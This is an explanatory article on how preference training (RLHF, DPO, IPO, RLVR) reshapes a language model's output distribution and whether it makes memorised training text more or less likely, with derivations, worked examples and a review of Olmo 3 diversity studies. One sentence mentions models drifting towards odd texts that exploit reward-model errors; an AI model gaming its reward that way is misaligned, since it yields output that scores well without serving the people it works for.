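# How RLHF changes a language model's output distribution and whether outputs reproduce training data

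## What are an output distribution, preference training and memorisation?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large corpus of books, web pages and code, then train it further so that it answers questions in ways people like. The best-known method for this second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. RLHF changes which texts a model is likely to write, so it may also change how often the model reproduces a document from its training corpus word for word. That matters to copyright owners. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, put the number of pending copyright suits over generative AI at more than a hundred.

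### From next-token probabilities to text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The *output distribution* for a prompt consists of one such product for every text that could follow the prompt, and these products add up to one.

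A passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of fifty successive tokens a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of about 0.61. At 0.9 per token the figure is about 0.005, and at 0.5 it is below one in a thousand trillion. A model that draws its tokens at random is therefore likely to write a long passage exactly only if it gives nearly every token a probability close to 1.

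A rule called the decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to pick a token at each step. Lemley and Cooper stress that this rule is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time, apart from small hardware differences. Using greedy decoding, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, with the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". The model continued with the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the top-ranked token had a very high probability at every step.

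Most chat products instead sample each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

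The choice of decoding rule can decide whether a passage appears at all. Suppose a passage has fifty tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding outputs the passage every time, since each token is the most probable at its step, while sampling at T = 1 would produce it about twice in a thousand trillion attempts. Drawing more samples also makes a passage more likely to appear. If its probability is p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The passage with a probability of 0.005 will almost certainly not appear in a single sample, but it has about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a hundred samples and more than a 99 per cent chance in a thousand. Companies also add other systems around their models, such as filters that block certain outputs, so what a user of ChatGPT or Claude sees is not a plain draw from the model's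 distribution.

### The stages of training

*Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the text. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, which is the sum of −log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) over the tokens of each document in the corpus. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Learning English and memorising a particular page both lower the loss, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

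The result is a *base model*, which does little except continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention John McCain, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, replies in two sentences and stops. All training after pretraining is called *post-training*.

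Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example answers written by people or, increasingly, by other models. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers normally exclude the prompt tokens from it, so the model learns to predict only the answers. Lambert reports that this stage used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3.

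Next comes the *reward model*, a second network that turns human judgements into a number. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from a public dataset called PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the annotator preferred that answer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

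P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An answer that scores two points above another has an 88 per cent probability of being preferred. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it falls as preferred answers score further above rejected ones. Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the probability nor the loss, so only the differences between scores matter.

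In the *reinforcement learning* stage the language model receives prompts without answers (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). It writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights. Answers that score better than expected become more probable and answers that score worse become less so. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

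Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the *reference model*, the model this stage started from, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(text) / π_ref(text)) over texts written by the model in training, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd texts that exploit errors in the reward model. At the objective's exact optimum, each text's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

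SFT raises the probability of texts that somebody supplies, including texts the model would almost never have written, while reinforcement learning scores only texts the model wrote itself. This matters for copying because a passage with a probability of one in a thousand trillion will not appear among the samples, so reinforcement learning cannot directly reward or penalise it. The passage's probability can still change as a side effect of training on other texts, because the probability of every text depends on the same weights.

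### DPO, IPO and RLVR

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) drops both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

which falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the gap counts. Lambert points out that in practice the probability of both answers often goes down, with the rejected answer falling further, so "training on preferred answers" does not guarantee that a model becomes more likely to write them.

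*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) limits how strongly a preference can influence the model. Liu and colleagues describe a family of objectives, due to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, that maximise the average of some function of q minus the usual KL penalty, where q is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to one from the reference model. If the function is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The log-odds grow without limit as q approaches one, so a pair on which all annotators agree can move DPO very far from the reference model. IPO uses q itself, which cannot exceed one, so the preference's influence stays bounded.

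Since these methods share their data and their purpose with RLHF, *preference training* serves here as the name for all of them.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) keeps the sampling but replaces human preference with a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code runs, and typically returns 1 or 0. According to Lambert, RLVR can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while SFT makes one or two passes, and many recipes for reasoning models leave out the KL penalty.

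### What a model could reproduce

"Training data" can therefore mean four different things, and training treats the text of each differently.

| Data | Usual origin of the text | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | Web pages, books, code | Raises the probability of every token |
| SFT answers | Human writers or other models | Raises the probability of the answer, usually not of its prompt |
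| Preference pairs | Models write the answers; people or other models choose between them | In RLHF, trains the reward model; in DPO and IPO, widens the gap between preferred and rejected answer |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | Users, annotators, collections of problems | Supplies the question; the loss applies to the model's own answers |

In RLHF, the reinforcement learning stage doesn't train the language model to predict the answers in the preference pairs, which affect it only through the reward model's scores. DPO trains the model on every token of both answers. Prompts used in reinforcement learning seem unlikely to be memorised, because the loss has no term for predicting them, but RLVR repeats them so many times that this is worth testing.

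### Memorised text and reproduced text

A model has *memorised* a text when it stores the text so that some prompt can make the model output it, verbatim or nearly so. *Reproduction*, which many papers call regurgitation, is when the model outputs that text. *Extraction* means deliberately prompting a model to see whether it reproduces the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, makes the same distinction, treating memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Cooper uses "memorisation" slightly more broadly, to include text that is stored in the weights in some form but that nobody can extract.

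Memorisation is a sharp peak in the output distribution, where one continuation is much more likely than the others. Lemley and Cooper compare it to a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. Researchers usually cannot locate a document in a model's weights, so they infer memorisation from what the model writes.

That inference is sound in only one direction. "Regurgitation implies memorization" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*), provided the match is too long for coincidence and the prompt did not supply the words. A model's failure to output a passage is much weaker evidence that it has not memorised it. The tester may have used the wrong prompt or drawn too few samples, or a filter may have removed the passage. Post-training may also have taught the model to respond differently to that prompt while the passage stayed in the weights.

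### Two questions about RLHF

How far preference training moves the output distribution, and in what direction, is a separate question from how it changes the probability of one particular document. Preference-trained models tend to show *narrowing*, a loss of variety among their outputs, but a model with less variety doesn't necessarily recite its training data. It could answer every request for a poem with the same poem of its own composition, which would be extreme narrowness with no copying. A base model's outputs could also be highly varied and still all be copied, if it recited a different web page each time it was sampled.

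The size of the shift also doesn't help much in predicting whether a passage becomes more or less likely. A model could stop writing the earlier passage, which had a probability of 0.005, and leave everything else in proportion, at a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats from the reference model. No measurement of variety would pick up that change. Making the passage certain would take about 5.3 nats. The direction of the change depends on how the passage scores as an answer to the prompt. Someone who asks for the text of a Shakespeare sonnet will prefer the exact words, but someone who asks for help with insomnia will probably not prefer a page copied from a sleep manual. Training with a reward model based on such judgements would therefore make the sonnet more likely and the copied page less likely.

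## Which distribution does RLHF aim at, and what happens there to a memorised passage?

For each prompt, the reinforcement learning objective has one best output distribution, given by a short formula. If we knew the reward of every possible answer, we could use the formula to calculate exactly how much less likely the copied sleep manual should become, and how much more likely the sonnet. Real training only moves towards that distribution, but the formula still shows which way training pushes a memorised passage and how strongly the KL penalty opposes that push.

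### The optimum and its derivation

Written out for one prompt with possible answers y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. If β is zero, the second sum disappears and the best model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that a better reward would not cure it: even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would favour a model that wrote the single best answer every time.

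When β is above zero, both sums fit under one logarithm, because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π\*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum only at π = π\*. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to imitating π\*.

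Z is a sum over every possible text, and nobody can compute it for a real model. It cancels, however, in a comparison of two answers:

log [π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

Training to the optimum takes the reference model's log-odds between two answers and adds the difference in their rewards, divided by β. An answer's own probability rises if its reward exceeds β log Z, a kind of average reward that gives more weight to high scores.

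### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. In one case they give, this is literally true: β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π\* is the distribution of the reference model's texts *given* that they are inoffensive.

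On this reading, a memorised passage is a text with a very high prior probability after certain prompts. To suppress it, a lower reward has to outweigh that prior, and β determines how much each point of reward counts. At β = 0.1, a reward one point below another output's divides the passage's odds against that output by about 22,000. At β = 1, the same difference divides them by less than three.

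DPO has the same optimum, although it never trains a reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z cancels out of the difference between two rewards, and putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this result, from Rafailov and colleagues' paper on DPO, to analyse RLHF and DPO together. The equivalence assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every answer. A real dataset has a few answers per prompt, and the DPO loss depends only on those. The probability of a memorised passage that appears in none of the pairs could therefore rise or fall without changing the loss.

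### A passage, a paraphrase and a refusal

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a memorised passage, a paraphrase of it and a refusal. In this invented example, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, about 7.4 and about 54.6. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 2.22 and 5.46, and dividing each product by their sum, 8.28, gives the third row of the table.

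| Rewards (passage, paraphrase, refusal) | β | Passage | Paraphrase | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| All equal | any | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With the rewards reversed, the passage rises from 0.60 to 0.93, so the same procedure can suppress copying or amplify it.

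At β = 0.5, the paraphrase becomes slightly less likely even though it has a higher reward than the passage, because its reward of 1 is below β log Z, which is about 1.06. Rewarding paraphrase more than copying doesn't guarantee more paraphrase if another output has an even higher reward.

At β = 2 the passage is still the most likely answer, although it has the lowest reward. Two answers are equally likely under the optimal model when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in their log reference probabilities (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). For the refusal and the passage, this value is 2 / log 6, or about 1.12. Above it, the optimal model recites the passage more often than it refuses.

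The last row may describe ordinary use best. Annotators don't see the pretraining corpus, so they have no reason to mark down a copied paragraph unless they recognise it. If a copied paragraph and an original one of similar quality get similar rewards, the optimum keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model. Both can still become more common as worse answers become rarer.

### The KL cost of removing or creating a passage

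How large a shift in the whole distribution does it take to change the fate of one passage? The answer is elementary mathematics and not a published finding about language models. Let q be the reference model's probability of some event, such as "the answer contains this passage", and let p be its probability after training. The KL divergence is then the sum of three costs: changing the event's probability, rearranging the texts inside the event, and rearranging the texts outside it. None of these can be negative, so

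KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p log (p/q) + (1 − p) log ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The two sides are equal if training doesn't change the relative odds among outputs inside the event or among those outside it. In the example with β = 0.5, the total divergence is about 1.06 nats. Making the passage rarer accounts for 0.63 of that, and moving probability from the paraphrase to the refusal accounts for the other 0.43.

If RLHF removes a passage completely, p = 0 and the bound becomes −log(1 − q), which is about 0.9 nats for a passage with an initial probability of 0.6. If RLHF makes a passage certain, p = 1 and the bound becomes −log q. A passage of fifty tokens, each with a probability of about 0.135, has an initial probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound for making it certain is about 100 nats.

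The penalties differ so much because the KL penalty is an average over what the *trained* model writes. Text the model has stopped writing adds nothing to that average, however common it used to be, while text it has started writing adds the full logarithm of the factor by which its probability rose.

Between the two extremes, raising that passage from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to one answer in a hundred takes a KL divergence of only about 0.94 nats, roughly the same as deleting the common one. A model with a modest KL divergence can therefore still occasionally recite a text that the reference model would practically never have produced. The divergence does limit how often this can happen. At 10 nats, the passage can appear in at most about one answer in ten. These figures are for one prompt, and a KL divergence averaged over thousands of prompts can stay small even if the distribution for one of them changes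 completely.

### Why the optimum is often sharp

Slocum and colleagues work out what the formula does to disagreement among people. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer y to its only rival. A reward model that fits these judgements exactly gives the two answers a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β)

The optimum raises the raters' preference to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, then at β = 0.1 a 60:40 preference becomes about 98:2, and an 80:20 preference becomes 99.9999:0.0001. At β = 0.01, even a 51:49 preference becomes about 98:2.

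In the same way, a small majority preference for or against copying could become a near-absolute rule. The starting odds are two to one in favour of the passage over the paraphrase. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the paraphrase, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would choose it about 97 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent preferred the exact words, the odds in favour of the passage would rise to more than a hundred to one.

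Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. If people have no strong preference between them, a model that picks the same one nearly every time has needlessly lost variety. But raters in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, disagree 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. In that case, amplifying the majority preference removes noise, as taking a vote would. They propose splitting the KL penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that rewards closeness to the reference model, with separate weights in place of the equal weights of ordinary RLHF.

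The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. With these values, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other at the optimum.

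GX-Chen and colleagues argue that narrowing depends more on whether the target distribution has many peaks than on the direction of the KL divergence. With a small β and unequal rewards, the target usually has one peak. Lambert gives the more common explanation, that a divergence averaged over the trained model's own outputs is "mode seeking" because the model can settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others without penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that this applies to models too rigid to fit several peaks, such as a single bell curve, and that a flexible enough model can match a target with many peaks.

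They tested this in a simulation with a hundred possible outputs and two good regions. The first had a reward of 0.75 and was fairly likely under the reference distribution; the second had a reward of 1 but was less likely. By the tie formula, the two regions should be equally likely after training at a β of about 0.132. As expected, the trained distribution favoured the first region at a β of 0.15 and the second at 0.10. Replacing the usual divergence with its reverse changed the shape of the optimum but didn't by itself preserve variety.

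Equal rewards can also leave the output distribution narrow, because they preserve any narrowness already in the reference model. If two correct proofs both score 1 and the reference model gives the memorised one a thousand times the probability of the original one, the ratio at the optimum is still a thousand to one. Lowering β doesn't change this ratio, because both proofs get the same reward.

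### When training overshoots the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results the formula doesn't fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured.

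By the formula, equal rewards should have kept the starting odds between 1 and 2. They should not have driven the less likely number out altogether, and they certainly should not have let it win, as it seems to have done in the runs that didn't settle on 1. Something in the course of training must have added to the effect. (When the researchers changed the rewards to compensate for the reference model's preference, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.)

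Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a feedback loop that could be responsible. They analyse a simplified learner with one adjustable score per outcome, trained on reward alone. Let aᵢ be the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. As training proceeds,

d/dt log (pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 and each earns a reward of 1, while a bad answer has a probability of 0.25 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, so both good answers are 0.25 above it. The right-hand side is 0.125 − 0.0625, which is positive. The more likely good answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. If a memorised solution and a fresh one are both correct, the memorised one would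 gain in the same way whenever it starts out more likely.

The collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable doesn't happen if all the answers have the same reward, because every aᵢ is then zero and the probabilities don't change. The push also weakens as the bad answers disappear, because the remaining answers have rewards close to the average. The theorem considers only reward. Sinha and colleagues write that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure", but by the derivation above the two forces balance exactly at π\*, where equally rewarded answers have the same relative odds as before training. With a tiny β the penalty is weak, and a run that stops early could show mostly the drift, which may be what happened in the experiment with 1 and 2.

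### Right-or-wrong rewards

RLVR is the purest case of equal rewards, because all correct answers get the same score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same perfect reward as one that gives many different correct answers. Adding a KL penalty distinguishes between them. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its correct ones scaled up by the same factor.

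This predicts that if the base model answers correctly a tenth of the time, training can make a memorised correct solution at most ten times as likely, and it raises the probability of every other correct solution by the same factor. The probability of a memorised solution that fails the check should fall towards zero. The filtered model's divergence from the base model is −log 0.1, or about 2.3 nats. This uses the same expression as the bound above, which Dymetman derives as the divergence needed to raise the share of correct answers.

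The filtered model would keep all the variety among correct answers, but Dymetman argues that real training tends not to reach it. A network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, in which case training has to balance correctness against closeness to the base model. When β is small, almost any gain in correctness outweighs the penalty for moving further from the base model. Concentrating on one correct answer is an easy way to be correct, because the network only has to learn which token comes next at each step. Dymetman describes this as memorising a single path.

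In a toy example of this effect, the outputs are the 27 sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. Dymetman trained a model that chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it cannot directly make the third digit match the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49 per cent to the six correct sequences that the trained model had dropped, and other settings of the same limited model came much closer to the filtered distribution. Even a model that could represent the filtered distribution collapsed when β was small enough.

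Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee, and a setting with 27 sequences is far simpler than a language model. The path that survives doesn't have to come from a training document. A memorised solution would have an advantage only because the base model already assigns it a high probability.

### Every output stays possible

By contrast, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) present a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical arguments and another to catch them. To keep the first model's errors varied, they add a KL penalty and a bonus for variety. They prove that if the reference model gives every output a positive probability, the optimum does too, and conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

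The proof is correct because π\*(y) is a positive number times an exponential, and exponentials are never zero. But a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the table, the passage at β = 0.1 has a probability of about one in 80 million. The theorem still holds, but a user would almost certainly never see the passage, so the distribution has collapsed in the sense that Slocum and GX-Chen mean. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest reward as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

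The guarantee also depends little on the KL penalty. Dymetman points out that standard language models give every text some positive probability. A model trained without the penalty would therefore have the same property.

The theorem implies that training with a KL penalty aims only to make a memorised passage rarer for the prompts that the reward covers, not to erase it. At a probability of one in 80 million, a hundred million samples would still have about a 70 per cent chance of including the passage at least once. That figure applies to one prompt, and the formula does not determine what the model would do with a prompt that was not used in RLHF training.

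### Where the formula stops being a guide

Real training runs stop before they reach π\*, and how far they fall short varies by text. A passage with a probability of 0.6 turns up in most of the model's samples, so a low reward acts on it from the first steps. At β = 0.01, a one-point advantage in reward would be enough at the optimum to make a passage with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ as likely as an answer that the reference model was nearly certain to give, but in practice training will never sample that passage. The formula is therefore more reliable about suppressing common passages than about creating rare ones. It also describes only the optimum, not how training approaches it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern that Bai and colleagues found at Anthropic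 in 2022.

The reward is a further source of error, since r(y) in the formula is the reward model's output, which can differ from what people want. In the early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues review, pairs of annotators agreed on about 70 per cent of comparisons. If 1/β is as large as 100, an error of 0.1 in a copied paragraph's score changes its odds by a factor of about 22,000.

The formula also doesn't cover methods for training reasoning models that omit the KL penalty. Dymetman cites two groups who argued in 2025 that the penalty is too conservative for training on long chains of reasoning. Without it, when several answers tie for the highest reward, every mixture of those answers is equally optimal. The outcome then depends on where the model started, which answers it happened to sample and when its developers stopped training. A memorised solution that passes the check could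 end up with any probability from 0 to 1.

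## How much do the outputs of real models narrow, and at which training stage?

Researchers measure a real model's narrowing directly because they can't calculate it from the formula for the optimum. They give the model the same prompt many times before and after a training stage, and compare how much the answers differ. Post-trained models usually write less varied answers than their base models. Studies disagree about which stage narrows outputs most, but much of the narrowing often happens before preference training starts.

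### Measuring variety

To compare the meaning of answers, researchers pass each one through a separate neural network that turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 for texts that the network treats as identical and near 0 for unrelated ones. The semantic diversity of a set of answers is

1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers)

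The *Vendi score* converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers the similarities form a K × K table. Dividing the table by K gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to one, and the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if all K answers are unrelated. Suppose a model gives only two different answers in sixteen attempts, and the two are unrelated. If each comes up eight times, the Vendi score is 2 and the semantic diversity is 0.53. If one comes up fifteen times and the other once, the score is 1.26 and the diversity is 0.125.

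Lexical variety is how much the wording differs between answers. A typical measure counts the distinct runs of one to five tokens in the whole set of answers and adjusts for length. Sixteen stories with the same plot in different words have high lexical variety but low semantic diversity.

Entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than its finished answers. First-token entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible first tokens of an answer. It is zero if the model always starts with the same token and about 0.69 nats if it has two equally likely first tokens. But a model that always begins with "Sure" may still continue in many ways, so *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) averages the entropy over the whole answer. The exponential of that average is the *branching factor*, the effective number of choices the model has at each token.

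Even a low branching factor allows many different texts. At a factor of 1.2, a fifty-token answer still has about 1.2⁵⁰, or 9,100, equally likely forms. A model reciting a memorised passage would have a branching factor very close to 1 throughout the passage.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues provided the early evidence on RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They found that RLHF reduced variety both among a model's answers to one prompt and across its answers to different prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras have since tracked this loss of variety through the stages of post-training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

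The researchers sampled 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, or saved versions, of Olmo 3, an open model family. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that share a base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO and RLVR. Instruct models answer directly and go through the same three stages, but their SFT data came from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so RLVR starts from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring the outputs, so their results cover only final answers.

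| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but a language-model judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's about 97 per cent of the time.

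On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished Think model had a Vendi score of 1.3, about the same as in the example where fifteen of sixteen answers were identical. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent, but added only 0.4 points to the Think model's 93 per cent because its answers so rarely differed.

Wording became more varied on average across the tasks, with the lexical score rising from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for the finished Think model, though it fell on GSM8K. For stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may be because base models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over within one answer, which lowers their lexical score. Still, a model can evidently keep making the same point in different words, which matters for copying because verbatim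 copying depends on wording.

Sampling temperature explains little of the loss of diversity. Lowering it from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the base model's semantic diversity by only 11 per cent.

The SFT figures in the table are hard to compare because SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. This second round of SFT restored a median of 40 per cent of the variety that the first round had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the broader data but accept that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. The table therefore doesn't show what the Instruct data would have done if applied directly to the base model.

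The 93 per cent for RL-Zero should also be read with caution, because training had changed little else on GSM8K, where these models solved between 50 and 61 per cent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. The amount of diversity kept also depended on the reward. The model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while models rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent.

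Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, and concluded that this recovered no diversity. Their scores for individual tasks support this for most tasks but not for summarization. On three summarization datasets, dropping the reasoning roughly doubled the finished model's semantic diversity (from 0.16 to 0.32 on one), though the summaries also got worse.

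### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A model's outputs become less varied when it stops making mistakes, but that loss is harmless. To separate it from genuine narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity falls equally in both groups, the whole loss is genuine narrowing, but if the correct answers stay as varied as before, training has only removed errors.

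They report that genuine narrowing, meaning lost diversity among correct answers, makes up 83 per cent of the total loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, they report 38 per cent. Their table of scores implies higher figures for both. On MBPP, diversity among all answers falls by 0.202, from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the finished Think model. Among correct answers it falls by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064, so genuine narrowing is about 65 per cent of the loss. The same calculation gives 62 per cent for the finished Instruct model on MBPP, and 91 to 95 per cent for the two models on IFEval. The reported 38 per cent may be the share due to removed errors, given by mistake, since 38 and 62 add up to 100.

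The share is lowest on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, where only about a tenth of the loss counts as genuine. All these shares are approximate because the averages in the second measurement cover different prompts for different models. A prompt is included only if the model solved it at least twice, and the base model solved far fewer problems than the finished models.

The ideal result of RLVR, Dymetman's filtered model, would show no genuine narrowing. The Think model narrowed considerably on GSM8K, where diversity among correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. RLVR can't explain most of this drop, because diversity had already fallen to 0.060 after SFT.

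### How much RLHF itself adds

The Olmo 3 study is limited as evidence about RLHF mainly because it does not isolate RLHF with a learned reward model. Its preference stage uses DPO and its last stage uses RLVR.

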